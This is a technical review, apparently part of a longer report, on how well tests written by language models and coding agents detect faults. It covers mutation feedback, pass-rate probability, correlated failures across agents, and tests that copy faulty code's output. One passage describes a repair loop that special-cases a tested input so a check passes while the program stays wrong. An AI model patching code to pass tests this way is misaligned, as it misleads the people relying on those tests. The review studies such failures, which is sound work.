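| Version of AdverTest | Faults detected (of 50) | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27 | 88% |
| Mutants from a rule-based tool | 23 | 86% |
| No details of the surviving mutants | 20 | 78% |
| Coverage feedback in place of mutants | 17 | 80% |
| Initial tests only, no loop | 13 | 69% |

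This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback so far. Telling the model which lines it had missed led to 17 detected faults, compared with 27 when it was told which mutants had survived. The four-fault advantage of model-written mutants over rule-based ones is less convincing, since it could easily be due to chance in a sample of 50.

For all of these figures, each tool wrote its tests for the corrected version of each program. Chang and colleagues then ran those tests on the faulty version, and counted the fault as detected if some test failed there but passed on the corrected code. They chose this order because a tool that starts from the faulty version would record the faulty behaviour as expected. The 66.63% is therefore the share of old faults that AdverTest's suite would catch if they were reintroduced, not the share that AdverTest would find in a program that already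 had them.

Starting from the corrected code can also give the test agent a hint. In the charting library JFreeChart, a block wider than its container produced a negative width, and the correction used a call to `Math.max`. One of AdverTest's mutants removed that call, which recreated the original fault, and the test agent wrote a test for it. In a Python project, the useful mutant altered an error-handling clause that the faulty version lacked, so someone with only the faulty program could not have made that mutant. Chang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but say that for most faults no mutant falls on code that the correction added.

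Kiele and colleagues tried to skip most of the loop by showing the model the existing tests and asking for a mutant that would pass them all. In the shop example, the model would see the tests at 60 and 10 and could mutate the boundary directly. They ran this on two sets of short Python problems, showing the model the few tests that came with each problem. A mutant counted as a verified fault if it passed those tests and failed a much larger suite.

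| Method | HumanEval problems | MBPP problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| Model doesn't see the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Rule-based tool | 4.4% | 5.7% |

Most of the mutants from the first method therefore reveal a real gap in the small suite, and few are equivalent or trivial. A loop like AdverTest would avoid many wasted runs by using this method. But Kiele and colleagues gave the model a correct solution and a problem description. They also did not write tests from the mutants, so the experiment measures how well a model finds gaps but not how many real faults such tests would catch.

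### Do planted faults stand in for real ones?

Just and colleagues tested the coupling effect on 357 faults that developers had found and fixed in five large Java programs. For each fault, they built pairs of test suites that differed only by the one test that exposed the fault. They then checked whether adding this test killed more mutants.

Just and colleagues found that for 73% of the real faults, the test that exposed the fault also killed mutants that the rest of the suite missed. Another 10% would have needed new or stronger mutation operators, such as one that swaps the arguments of a call. The remaining 17% had no counterpart among simple mutants, in some cases because the fix changed the whole algorithm. In 258 of the 480 pairs of test suites compared with and without the fault-exposing test, adding that test did not increase coverage, so measuring coverage alone would not have shown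 its benefit. The researchers also generated about 35,000 suites with three automatic tools. Suites that killed more mutants tended to detect more real faults, even after controlling for coverage, and fault detection correlated more strongly with mutants killed than with coverage.

These results support mutation feedback, but the 73% only shows that a test which catches the real fault usually kills some additional mutant. A feedback loop depends on the reverse, that a test written to kill the mutant will catch the real fault, and there may be several ways to kill a mutant and still miss the fault. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) measured the strength of this link for 32,002 mutants and 144 real faults. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, and about half of the faults had at least one strongly coupled mutant.

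In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), Papadakis, Shin and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for mutants that Inozemtseva and Holmes had made for coverage. Among suites of equal size, mutation score correlated only weakly with real fault detection. Yet the suites with the highest scores detected significantly more faults than random suites of the same size. These findings are compatible because a score can be too noisy to rank ordinary suites and still be worth raising. Papadakis and colleagues therefore conclude that mutants give good guidance for improving a suite.

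### Scores on suites that models wrote

Those studies used tests written by people or generated by older tools. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) repeated the analysis with 101,123 tests that 11 language models wrote for 318 Java methods. Each method had once contained a real fault. When the models worked from the corrected code, the models whose tests had higher average mutation scores also tended to detect more of the faults. The correlation was r = 0.863, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

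Branch coverage correlated just as strongly, at r = 0.861. Both figures come from only 13 data points, which include two models that Zhao and colleagues ran in two modes each. Among suites by the same model, the correlations were weak for both measures. Suite size made little difference, unlike in the older studies. This is probably because each model chose how many tests to write for a method, whereas the older experiments drew suites of a set size from a large pool.

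The scores therefore look useful for choosing between models, but much less useful for judging whether one batch of a model's tests is better than another. A refinement loop is closer to the second case, but Zhao and colleagues compared random selections of methods, so they did not measure what happens when a tool raises the score on one particular method. The AdverTest experiment came closer to measuring this and found a benefit.

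A test suite can also score highly while missing entire categories of tests. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) used four prompting methods to have four models, including GPT-5.4, write tests for 895 complex Java functions, then checked what kinds of input and behaviour the working tests exercised. The models, like people, mostly tested cases in which nothing goes wrong. Their working tests covered the values "true" and "false" more than 93% of the time where these applied, but null inputs only 34.8% of the time, empty inputs 38.8% and negative numbers 23.8%.

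The tests did even worse on error handling, detecting only 10% of the cases in which Shi and colleagues emptied a block of code that deals with errors. PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, reported a much higher rate, 44.5%, for the same kind of block, partly because it produced mutants for fewer than half of these blocks. It produced mutants for only 1.4% of the statements that deliberately raise an error. A mutation score covers only the faults that the tool plants, so a loop guided by PIT would almost never prompt a test of those statements.

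One of the four prompting methods gave the model a single round of feedback on PIT's surviving mutants. With GPT-5.4, adding this feedback to an otherwise identical method raised coverage of negative inputs from 43% to 62%, but raised the score for error-handling blocks only from 11% to 13%. These results are consistent with the feedback helping mainly where PIT has planted a fault.

### When the program is already wrong

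Shi and colleagues treated each function as correct, so they classified 623 generated tests whose expected results disagreed with the code as having a wrong oracle. That is reasonable for regression testing, but if a program had a real fault, some of the tests classified this way would have revealed it.

Zhao and colleagues tested this directly by also giving the models the faulty version of each method. One method compares two pieces of text, and should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if Java stores them as different types. The faulty version returned "false" for such a pair. A model shown the corrected code wrote a test that expected "true", but when shown the faulty code it wrote the same comparison and expected "false". The second test used an input that could expose the fault, but its expected result matched the faulty behaviour, so the test would pass on the faulty code.

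When the starting code was faulty, coverage was only weakly related to whether the tests detected the fault, both within and across models. Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for this case. Mutation testing requires a suite that passes on the original program, so the tool would first have to remove every test that exposed the fault, and the score would cover only the remaining tests. A coding agent faces the same problem with a program it has just written. It can plant faults only after its own tests pass, and by then it may have changed or deleted a test that correctly failed.

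## What a passed test proves when one source writes both code and test

Suppose an agent writes a program and its tests, and all the tests pass. How strongly this supports the program depends on two numbers that no test report contains: p, the chance that an attempt by this agent is right, and the false pass rate f, the chance that a wrong program passes the tests.

### From a pass to a probability

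Assume for now that right programs always pass. With p = 0.7 and f = 0.2, 70 of every 100 attempts are right and pass, and 6 of the 30 wrong ones pass too. That makes 76 passing programs, of which 70, or 92%, are right. In general,

P(right | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)f).

| Chance that an attempt is right | f = 0.2 | f = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7 | 92% | 73% |
| p = 0.1 | 36% | 12% |

A pass multiplies the odds that the program is right by 1/f. When f is 0.2, the odds rise fivefold. When f is 0.85, they rise by less than a fifth, so a pass provides hardly any evidence. In the bottom row, a fairly good suite catches four out of five wrong programs, but the weak programmer writes so many wrong programs that most of those that pass are still wrong.

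A suite's false pass rate depends partly on the kind of mistakes the programmer makes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measured the rate for 17 models on the HumanEval problems, using the original short test suites as the check and much larger suites as the truth. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. A strong model's mistakes are presumably subtler, so a short suite misses more of them.

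Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that weaker models produced more "false positives". This finding and Iyengar's can both be true, even though they seem opposed, because Stroebl and colleagues counted the share of passing programs that are wrong, whereas Iyengar counted the share of wrong programs that pass. If a strong model wrote correct programs 90% of the time (p = 0.9) and 31% of its wrong programs passed (f = 0.31), 97% of its passing programs would be right. For a weak model with p = 0.1 and f = 0.015, only 88% would be right, even though the suite caught nearly all of its wrong programs.

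### Retrying until the tests pass

One response to a failed test is to throw the program away and write a new one. If the attempts are independent, this makes it more likely that the agent ends up with a passing program, but it doesn't make that program any more trustworthy. Each attempt passes with probability s = p + (1 − p)f, and Iyengar shows that the chance of ending up with a right program after at most N attempts is

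S<sub>N</sub> = (p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)<sup>N</sup>).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1 and the expression approaches p/s, the earlier formula. With p = 0.1 and f = 0.2, ten attempts give a 34% chance of success, and no number of attempts gives more than 36%. There is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten attempts is right, but a wrong program often passes the test first.

Stroebl and colleagues found that this ceiling can be lower than a better model's accuracy on a single attempt. They had models of varying strength solve two standard sets of short Python problems, kept the programs that passed the original tests, and ran those on far more extensive suites. For many of the weaker models, the share of these programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so these models could not match GPT-4o by retrying, even with unlimited computing time.

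The calculation so far assumes that every task is equally hard. In practice, a failed attempt suggests that the task is hard, so later passes deserve less trust than earlier ones. Stroebl and colleagues model this with two kinds of task. From their data on Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that 58% of tasks were easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% were hard, with 13% correct. The false pass rate was 0.25. With these values, a program that passes on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time. If the first pass comes on the second attempt, the program is correct 58% of the time, and if it comes on the third, 42%.

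Unlimited retries would raise the share of tasks that end with a right program from 56% to 72%. They would also raise the share that end with a wrong program from 11% to 28%. Whether that is a good trade depends on the cost of a bug. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a wrong program costs four times as much as a right one is worth, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four models they tested this way, even with free computing. (For some older models, later passes lost reliability more slowly, so more retries were worthwhile when bugs were cheap.)

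### When the tests also reject right code

The tests in those experiments were written by people, and Stroebl and colleagues left out problems where they rejected a program that passed the larger suite. An agent's own tests are less dependable. If t is the share of right programs that pass, the formula becomes

P(right | pass) = tp / (tp + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.7, f = 0.2 and t = 0.5, 85% of the programs that pass are right, down from 92%. Rejecting right programs therefore wastes attempts and also leaves a larger proportion of wrong ones among those that pass. If f equals t, a pass provides no evidence, and if f is larger than t, a pass is evidence against the program. On the rough figures in *Built on Broken Assumptions*, Fable 5's suites accepted 87% of wrong programs but only 56% of correct ones, so passing them would be evidence against a program.

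In the shop example, a single incorrect test can cause the worst case. If the agent's suite requires a fee of 5 on an order of 50, every correct program fails, so an agent that keeps the test and retries until everything passes will end up with a wrong program. Stroebl and colleagues say a check might reject every correct solution, but that it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

False rejections do the most harm when there is no second attempt. In an example from Iyengar, a language model judged an agent's fixes for real software issues, with one fix per issue. Submitting every fix resolved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting only the fixes that the judge rated above 0.5 resolved 25.1%.

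### When repairs learn from failures

After a failure, a coding agent usually reads the error message and edits the program instead of starting over, so its attempts aren't independent and the ceiling above doesn't directly apply. The formula still holds for the repaired program, but with new values of p and f.

A correct test can raise p considerably. If the agent learns that an order of 50 should cost 0 to ship and currently costs 5, the fix it is likely to write is the right one. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 while f stays at 0.2 would raise the chance that a passing program is right from 36% to 83%.

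But repairing a program until it passes can also raise f, because the agent may fix only what the tests check. If a program charges everyone 5 and fails the test at 60, adding a special case for orders of exactly 60 makes the test pass but leaves the program wrong. If repairs raised p only to 0.2 and f to 0.85, the chance that a passing program is right would fall to 23%. Later sections describe experiments that measure both effects, since theory alone can't determine which is larger.

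### Why separate attempts go wrong together

When an agent writes its own tests, f depends heavily on whether the code and the tests contain the same mistakes. A test misses a fault only if it doesn't check the affected output or if it expects the same wrong result that the code produces. In the shop example, a test at 50 exposes the fault if it expects 0, and also if it wrongly expects 3.

If mistakes in the code and the tests were unrelated, even an unreliable test writer would catch most faults on the inputs it tried. N-version programming, an old engineering idea, relies on the same reasoning. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. This works very well if the versions fail independently.

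Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why they generally won't, even if the teams never communicate. Imagine the whole population of programmers who might write the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion whose version fails on input x. This is a measure of how difficult x is. Two programmers picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

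P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

Only the first term would appear under independence. The excess is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose two versions each fail half the time on the same 10% of inputs and never elsewhere. Each version then fails on 5% of inputs overall, and both fail together on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%. That is ten times the rate if their failures were independent, which would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. When one version fails, the other also fails 50% of the time, compared with 5% under independence.

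The effect is small when difficulty varies little between inputs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate is 0.4 on half of the inputs and 0.6 on the rest. Two versions then fail together 26% of the time, against 25% if their failures were independent. For reliable software, they thought difficulty was likely to vary much more, with almost all inputs easy and a few hard. In one hypothetical case of this kind, using five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold, while independence would have reduced them more than a hundred-thousandfold. Reaching a failure rate below one in a billion took 17 versions, compared with 5 under independence. On inputs that more than half of the programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote worse.

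The same model can describe a test if the second "version" is whatever works out the expected result. In the example with 5% failures, the possibilities are:

| Who works out the expected result | Code and expected result both wrong |
|---|---|
| A source whose mistakes are unrelated to the code's | 0.25% of inputs |
| A separate attempt by the same kind of programmer | 2.5% |
| A source that repeats every mistake in the code | 5% |

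Having a fresh session of the same model write the tests corresponds at best to the middle row. A session that is also given the code, or keeps its earlier interpretation of the task, may be closer to the bottom row, which the next section examines. A different model may do better. If different inputs are hard for the two sources, the joint failure rate is the mean of θ<sub>A</sub>θ<sub>B</sub>, which can be lower than the independent rate when one source's hard inputs are easy for the other.

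These figures are upper limits on the harm, since two wrong answers don't have to match. For a yes-or-no output, though, they always do.

### Testing independence with people and with models

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption directly. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on a million more inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

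Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed. In one shared mistake, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. In another, programmers checking whether three points lie on a line forgot one of the two possible arrangements.

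Some engineers had proposed running two versions of a program on large numbers of inputs and treating agreement as proof of correctness, because working out the right outputs by hand took a lot of work. An agent does something similar when it derives both the code and the expected results from its own understanding of the task. Knight and Leveson point out that this argument holds only if the two versions very rarely fail on the same input. They limit their conclusion to the one program they studied, and say that N-version programming may still be useful if designers don't assume that versions fail independently.

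*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same specification but used coding agents instead of students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the million inputs that followed. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, while 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

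Changing the programming language or the agent often did not change which inputs caused failures. Of 146 pairs of faulty versions in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of these failures came from two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is enough when the points form a long, flat triangle.

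Ron and colleagues also applied majority voting to every group of three versions. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single versions to 131 for groups of three, and the share with no failures rose from 56% to 68%. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with agents is useful.

One very bad program accounted for more than half of all the failures, so the averages overstate the gain for most versions. The other 47 versions averaged about 173 failures. Voting also did little to correct the mistake that many versions shared. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, compared with 429 for a single version at the 95th percentile for failures.

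*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a much broader range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems, under three styles of prompt. The researchers dropped programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. The share rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where careful testing matters most.

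Their chance level is calculated as if every test were equally hard, which is the only case where Eckhardt and Lee's model gives independence. Some of the overlap may therefore come from tests that are hard for everybody rather than from identical mistakes in the code. But Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same fault.

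| Number of versions | Average reliability | Share of the possible gain, all combinations | Share of the possible gain, same model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | | |
| 3 | 0.90 | 43% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.91 | 44% | 24% |

The possible gain here is what voting would have added if failures were independent. Combining different models helped more than combining different languages, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. The most reliable pairing of models still reached only 0.97, below the best single model's 0.98. The study did not include the largest models of its time, and stronger models had more distinctive failures, so newer ones may combine better. But different attempts by the same strong model tended to fail on the same inputs.

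Repeated checking by models has a similar limit. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Taking the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers (f) from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right answers (t) from 93.1% to 95.5%. Because f grew by a larger factor than t, the extra checks slightly weakened the evidence from a pass. On a set of science questions, where the judges' mistakes were less widely shared, taking nine judgements helped by up to 4.8 percentage points.

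None of these experiments paired a program with a test suite. Shared mistakes might be less common between code and tests than between two programs, because a test writer only has to get particular cases right, which can be easier than writing code that handles all of them. Still, the experiments suggest that separate attempts alone are a weak safeguard against shared mistakes. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming that separate attempts fail independently at the reliability life-critical software needs.

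### The part played by the specification

An ambiguous specification can cause shared mistakes because everyone works from the same text. Ron and colleagues found one case in the missile-defence task, where the specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle. The two agree in exact arithmetic but give different answers under the task's rounding rule.

They attribute many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are "particularly hard or ambiguous", but difficulty seems to have mattered more than ambiguity. The mistake about the circle was a geometry error on a point where the specification was clear. Knight and Leveson had refined the same specification after an earlier experiment, and judged that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from ambiguity or gaps in it. Nogueira and colleagues chose contest problems because each has an exact statement and one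 correct behaviour, but failures still coincided.

A clearer specification should therefore remove some shared mistakes, but not those that occur because the task is hard. A more capable test writer can avoid those by working out the right answer from a clear text. But when a shop's rule just says "free shipping from around 50", another test writer can only add another guess, so somebody has to ask the shop.

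### Programs that can be checked through their own outputs

For some problems, one can check a program reliably without a second program or a list of expected results. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan made this idea precise with the program checker. A checker receives a program and one input, may run the program on other inputs, and then reports either that the output on the given input is correct or that the program is faulty. It should report the output correct if the program is right on every input, and report a fault if the output on the given input is wrong. In each case, the chance of error must be at most 1/2<sup>k</sup>, where the user chooses k.

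The checker must also do less work than solving the problem from scratch, not counting the program's own running time. Otherwise, a second program for the same problem would qualify as a checker, and it could have the same faults as the first.

One example is a checker for programs that decide whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If a program says they are different, the checker secretly picks one of the two at random, scrambles its labels, and runs the program to compare the result with the first network. A correct program's answer shows which network the checker picked. If the networks are really the same, the scrambled copy could have come from either, so the program's answer identifies the wrong one half the time. After twenty rounds, the program's chance of escaping detection is less than one in a million.

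Freivalds' check for matrix multiplication is simpler. Suppose a program multiplies two n × n matrices A and B and returns C. Computing the product again by the ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications. Instead, the check picks a list r of n random zeros and ones, and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes only about 3n². If C is right, the two always agree. For example, let

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), and C = (19 22; 43 51),

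where a semicolon starts a new row. The last entry of C should be 50. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) and Cr is (22, 51), so the check finds the error. With r = (1, 0), both are (19, 43) and the error goes unnoticed. Two of the four possible choices of r reveal it.

Any wrong C passes the check at most half the time. If C is wrong, D = AB − C has a nonzero entry. With the other entries of r fixed, changing the entry of r that multiplies this one from 0 to 1 changes the corresponding entry of Dr, so at most one of the two values can make that entry zero, as passing requires. Repeating the check k times with new random choices reduces the chance of missing an error to at most 1/2<sup>k</sup>, whatever mistake the program made.

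A known property can sometimes also repair an output. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains a method by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld that first tests whether a program is right on most inputs, then uses it to get reliable answers on all of them. Suppose the function f is linear, so that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), and a program P computes it with occasional errors. To find f(x), pick a random r and return

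P(x + r) − P(r).

If P is right on both x + r and r, the result is f(x + r) − f(r) = f(x). The method works because x + r is a uniformly random input, as the lecture notes *Linearity Testing* point out, so P's chance of failing on it doesn't depend on x. If P is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time for every x, and taking the most common answer over several choices of r makes errors rarer.

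For instance, let f(x) = 3x modulo 101 (the remainder after dividing by 101), and let P be wrong only at x = 50. To find f(50) with r = 20, the method computes P(70) − P(20) = 8 − 60, which is 49 modulo 101. This is the correct value, even though P(50) is wrong. Only two of the 101 choices of r use the faulty output.

The preliminary test can check whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y) for random x and y. According to *Linearity Testing*, for functions on strings of bits, a program that fails this check 1% of the time differs from some linear function on at most 4.5% of inputs. But that may be the wrong linear function. A program that computes 5x instead of 3x passes the check every time, just as an agent's code can pass all its tests when both are based on the same misreading. To rule this out, the tester also needs to know something about the intended function f, such as f(1) = 3.

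In each case the check needs mathematical knowledge from outside the program, such as the definition of a matrix product or the linearity of the function. Many ordinary programs have no property strong enough to determine the right output. An agent can also propose a property and test it on many inputs, as a later section describes, but it may also misread the task when it writes the property. In the shop example, it seems safe to require that the shipping fee never rises as the order grows. The programs with `>` and `>=` both meet that requirement, and only the shop's own rule determines the fee at 50.

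## Experiments on tests written after seeing the code

A model that tests its own program can repeat the program's mistake in two ways. In the shop example, it may look at `total > 50`, work out that an order of 50 costs 5 to ship, and write that result into the test. This copying can happen only if the code is in the model's context, the text it can see. The model may also misread "50 or more" in the task a second time. This misreading could recur even in a fresh session that contains only the task.

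Copying is the easier problem to prevent. An agent can write its tests before the code, or leave them to a session that hasn't seen the code. Several experiments have measured how much this helps.

### Tests for a model's own faulty programs

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, ran the most direct comparison. They had five models attempt tasks from three standard collections of Python problems, ten times per task, and kept the programs that ran but gave wrong outputs. They discarded any program that failed more than half of the collection's own tests and, if several remained for a task, kept the one that failed the fewest.

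The models then wrote tests for these programs. Some sessions contained only the task description, some the description and the faulty code, and some only the code. To imitate an ordinary session with a coding agent, the researchers also asked for tests in a conversation where the faulty program appeared as the model's previous answer. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. The loop repaired tests that did not compile but, unlike YATE, did not change their expected results, so a test could still expect a result that the code did not produce.

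Tests written from the task alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code in the same conversation. Neither figure is a general detection rate, because the selection removed easy faults and favoured hard ones. The gap is more informative, and all five models showed it. The table gives the percentage points of detection that each model lost compared with tests from the task alone:

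| Model | Task and code in a fresh session | Same conversation as the code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |

(The paper gives the average loss in the same conversation as 11.7 points, but these five figures average 12.7.)

The two columns are similar, so the harm seems to come from seeing the code, whether or not the model has just written it. A real agent's session would also contain its plans and earlier test runs, which might add to the effect. Detection was only 1.9 points higher when the model had the task description alongside the code than when it had the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model.

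Prompts that asked for more careful thought did not remove the loss. Konstantinou and colleagues had the model reason about the expected behaviour before writing tests (chain-of-thought), answer checking questions about its first draft and correct it (chain-of-verification), or summarise the code first. With each method, detection stayed roughly 13 to 16 points lower than when the model was given the task alone.

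The number of tests doesn't explain the gap either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with chain-of-verification, compared with 4,374 when it worked from the task alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults. Every model's tests covered more than 95% of lines, whether it wrote them from the task alone or in the same conversation.

A better clue is how often the tests made the faulty and correct programs behave differently, regardless of the result the tests expected. Tests written from the task alone often did this least, yet they detected the most faults. In the shop example, a model that sees the code would be at least as likely to try an order of 50, but more likely to expect 5. Konstantinou and colleagues did not check the expected results directly, but the pattern suggests that the problem lies there.

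Hiding the code helped even when the task descriptions were poor. For one of the three collections, the researchers also tested versions of each description with missing details, vague words or altered formatting. Tests written from these versions alone still had a fault detection rate about 11 to 14 points higher than tests written from the original description and the code.

This is good evidence for writing tests before code. But it doesn't show that an agent would write better programs, because the programs in the experiment stayed the same. An agent such as TDD-Agent can also rewrite its early tests after seeing its code, which might bring the copying back.

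### Which tests the code has misled

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, found a similar effect in 11 older models, including GPT-4. Adding a wrong program to the task description lowered the share of tests that a correct program would pass from about 72% to 47%. The rate at which the tests detected the wrong program's fault fell less, from 69% to 63%, but it was only 42% when the models were given the wrong program without the description.

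The description therefore added about 21 points here, compared with 1.9 in the later study. One possible reason is that Huang and colleagues picked a wrong program at random for each task. Their set would contain more easy faults, which a model can detect by comparing the code with the description.

Huang and colleagues measured how far the code had misled the models by counting every test that passed on the wrong program. These made up 34.8% of tests when the models saw only the wrong program and 26.3% when they saw only a correct one. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, object that most such tests are good because they also pass on the corrected program, as the shop's tests at 60 and 10 do. Zhao and colleagues therefore count only misguided tests, which pass on the faulty code and fail on the corrected code. In their data, 94%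 of the tests that passed on faulty code also passed on the corrected code, so Huang's method would have given a count about 16 times as high.

They used the same 318 Java methods and 11 models from 2025 as in their replication study. One of the methods is `StringUtils.equals`, the text comparison described earlier. Its faulty version uses the comparison built into `String`, one of Java's types for text, which returns "true" only if the other text is also a `String`. The corrected version compares the characters when the types differ. The model that saw the faulty version found an input that exposes the fault, "abc" stored as two different types, but copied the faulty version's wrong result into its test.

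On average, each model wrote the following tests:

| | Faulty code in view | Corrected code in view |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 3,541 | 3,579 |
| Misguided tests | 138 (3.8%) | 16 (0.5%) |
| Tests that detect the fault | 104 (3.0%) | 304 (8.5%) |

Faulty code led to about eight times as many misguided tests as corrected code, and two thirds fewer useful ones. The right-hand column is only a reference point, because someone looking for an unknown fault doesn't have the corrected code.

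Zhao and colleagues also looked for the effect in the probabilities that a model assigns to a finished test. For a test T made up of tokens t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub> and so on (the pieces of text that a model produces one at a time), and code C in the context, they calculated the average

S(T, C) = (1/|T|) × Σ log P(t<sub>i</sub> | C, t<sub>1</sub>, …, t<sub>i−1</sub>),

where |T| is the number of tokens. A score closer to zero means that the model finds the test more likely. DeepSeek-V3, scoring tests that other developers' models had written, gave misguided tests an average of −1.21 with the faulty code in context and −1.31 with the corrected code. For tests that detect the fault, the order reversed, with −1.30 and −1.23. The differences look small, but they apply to every token. Over 50 tokens, a gap of 0.1 makes the whole test about 150 times as likely. Two other models showed the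 same pattern.

### Replacing the code with a description

If the code causes the copying, a tool can remove the code before the model writes the tests. But many methods have no written specification to use instead. Zhao and colleagues therefore had the model read the code and describe what the method was meant to do, without quoting the code. They then asked for tests in a new prompt that contained the description but not the method's code.

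They also tried a stricter version, in which the model first had to look for logical mistakes and missing checks, then describe how the method would work with these problems fixed. Every prompt also included information about the surrounding class. The table shows the average number of methods, out of 318, with at least one test of each kind.

| What the model saw when writing tests | Methods with a misguided test | Methods with a detected fault |
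|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 62 | 45 |
| Faulty code and description | 61 | 52 |
| Faulty code, with a request to look for faults first | 66 | 54 |
| Neither code nor description | 29 | 55 |
| Description only | 48 | 73 |
| Description only, from the stricter version | 42 | 87 |

The models detected faults in more methods when they saw neither the code nor a description than when they saw the faulty code. But they were largely guessing, and only 57% of those tests passed on either version of the method, compared with 81% of the tests written from descriptions. Adding a description to the code helped much less than replacing the code with one. For `StringUtils.equals`, replacing the code with a description led the model to expect "true", so the test exposed the fault.

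The stricter description helped with a method in JFreeChart that puts a tooltip into a web page. The faulty code inserted the text without escaping characters that have a special meaning in HTML. The simple description said that the text "should be properly escaped" but treated this as the caller's job, and the model wrote three misguided tests. The stricter description made it the method's job, and the model wrote five tests that detected the fault. However, when the model looks for faults, it sometimes "corrects" behaviour that was right. The share of tests that failed on both versions of the code rose from about 16% to 18%.

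Liang and colleagues warned that a description can carry a fault over from the code. Zhao and colleagues and an outside annotator read all 636 stricter descriptions by two of the models and found that some did, though more gave the correct behaviour. Of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 318 descriptions, 48 preserved the fault and 198 gave the correct behaviour. For Qwen3-Coder-Plus, the figures were 66 and 151. Only 80 of Gemini's 198 correct descriptions led to a test that detected the fault.

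Some of this success may depend on the choice of programs. Defects4J consists of well-known open-source projects, so a model may have learned from public documentation how `StringUtils.equals` should behave. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that models may lack this background for private or specialised software. In the shop example, nothing in the faulty function shows that an order of exactly 50 should ship free, so the description would probably read "over 50" and preserve the fault.

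By contrast, summaries did not help in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment. The two results may be compatible if the model could still see the code when it wrote the tests, because Zhao and colleagues found that a description adds little in that case. The studies also used different baselines. Konstantinou and colleagues compared summaries with the original task description, which is better than anything a model can reconstruct from faulty code. An agent that has the original description should therefore use it.

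Zhao and colleagues also ran a refinement loop, which sent back the error messages from tests that did not run and asked the model to revise its suite. With the faulty code in the prompt, three rounds added about 18 tests that detected the fault and 32 misguided ones, which treated the faulty behaviour as correct. With the description in place of the code, they added about 36 tests that detected the fault and 18 misguided ones.

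### Misguided tests as the software changes

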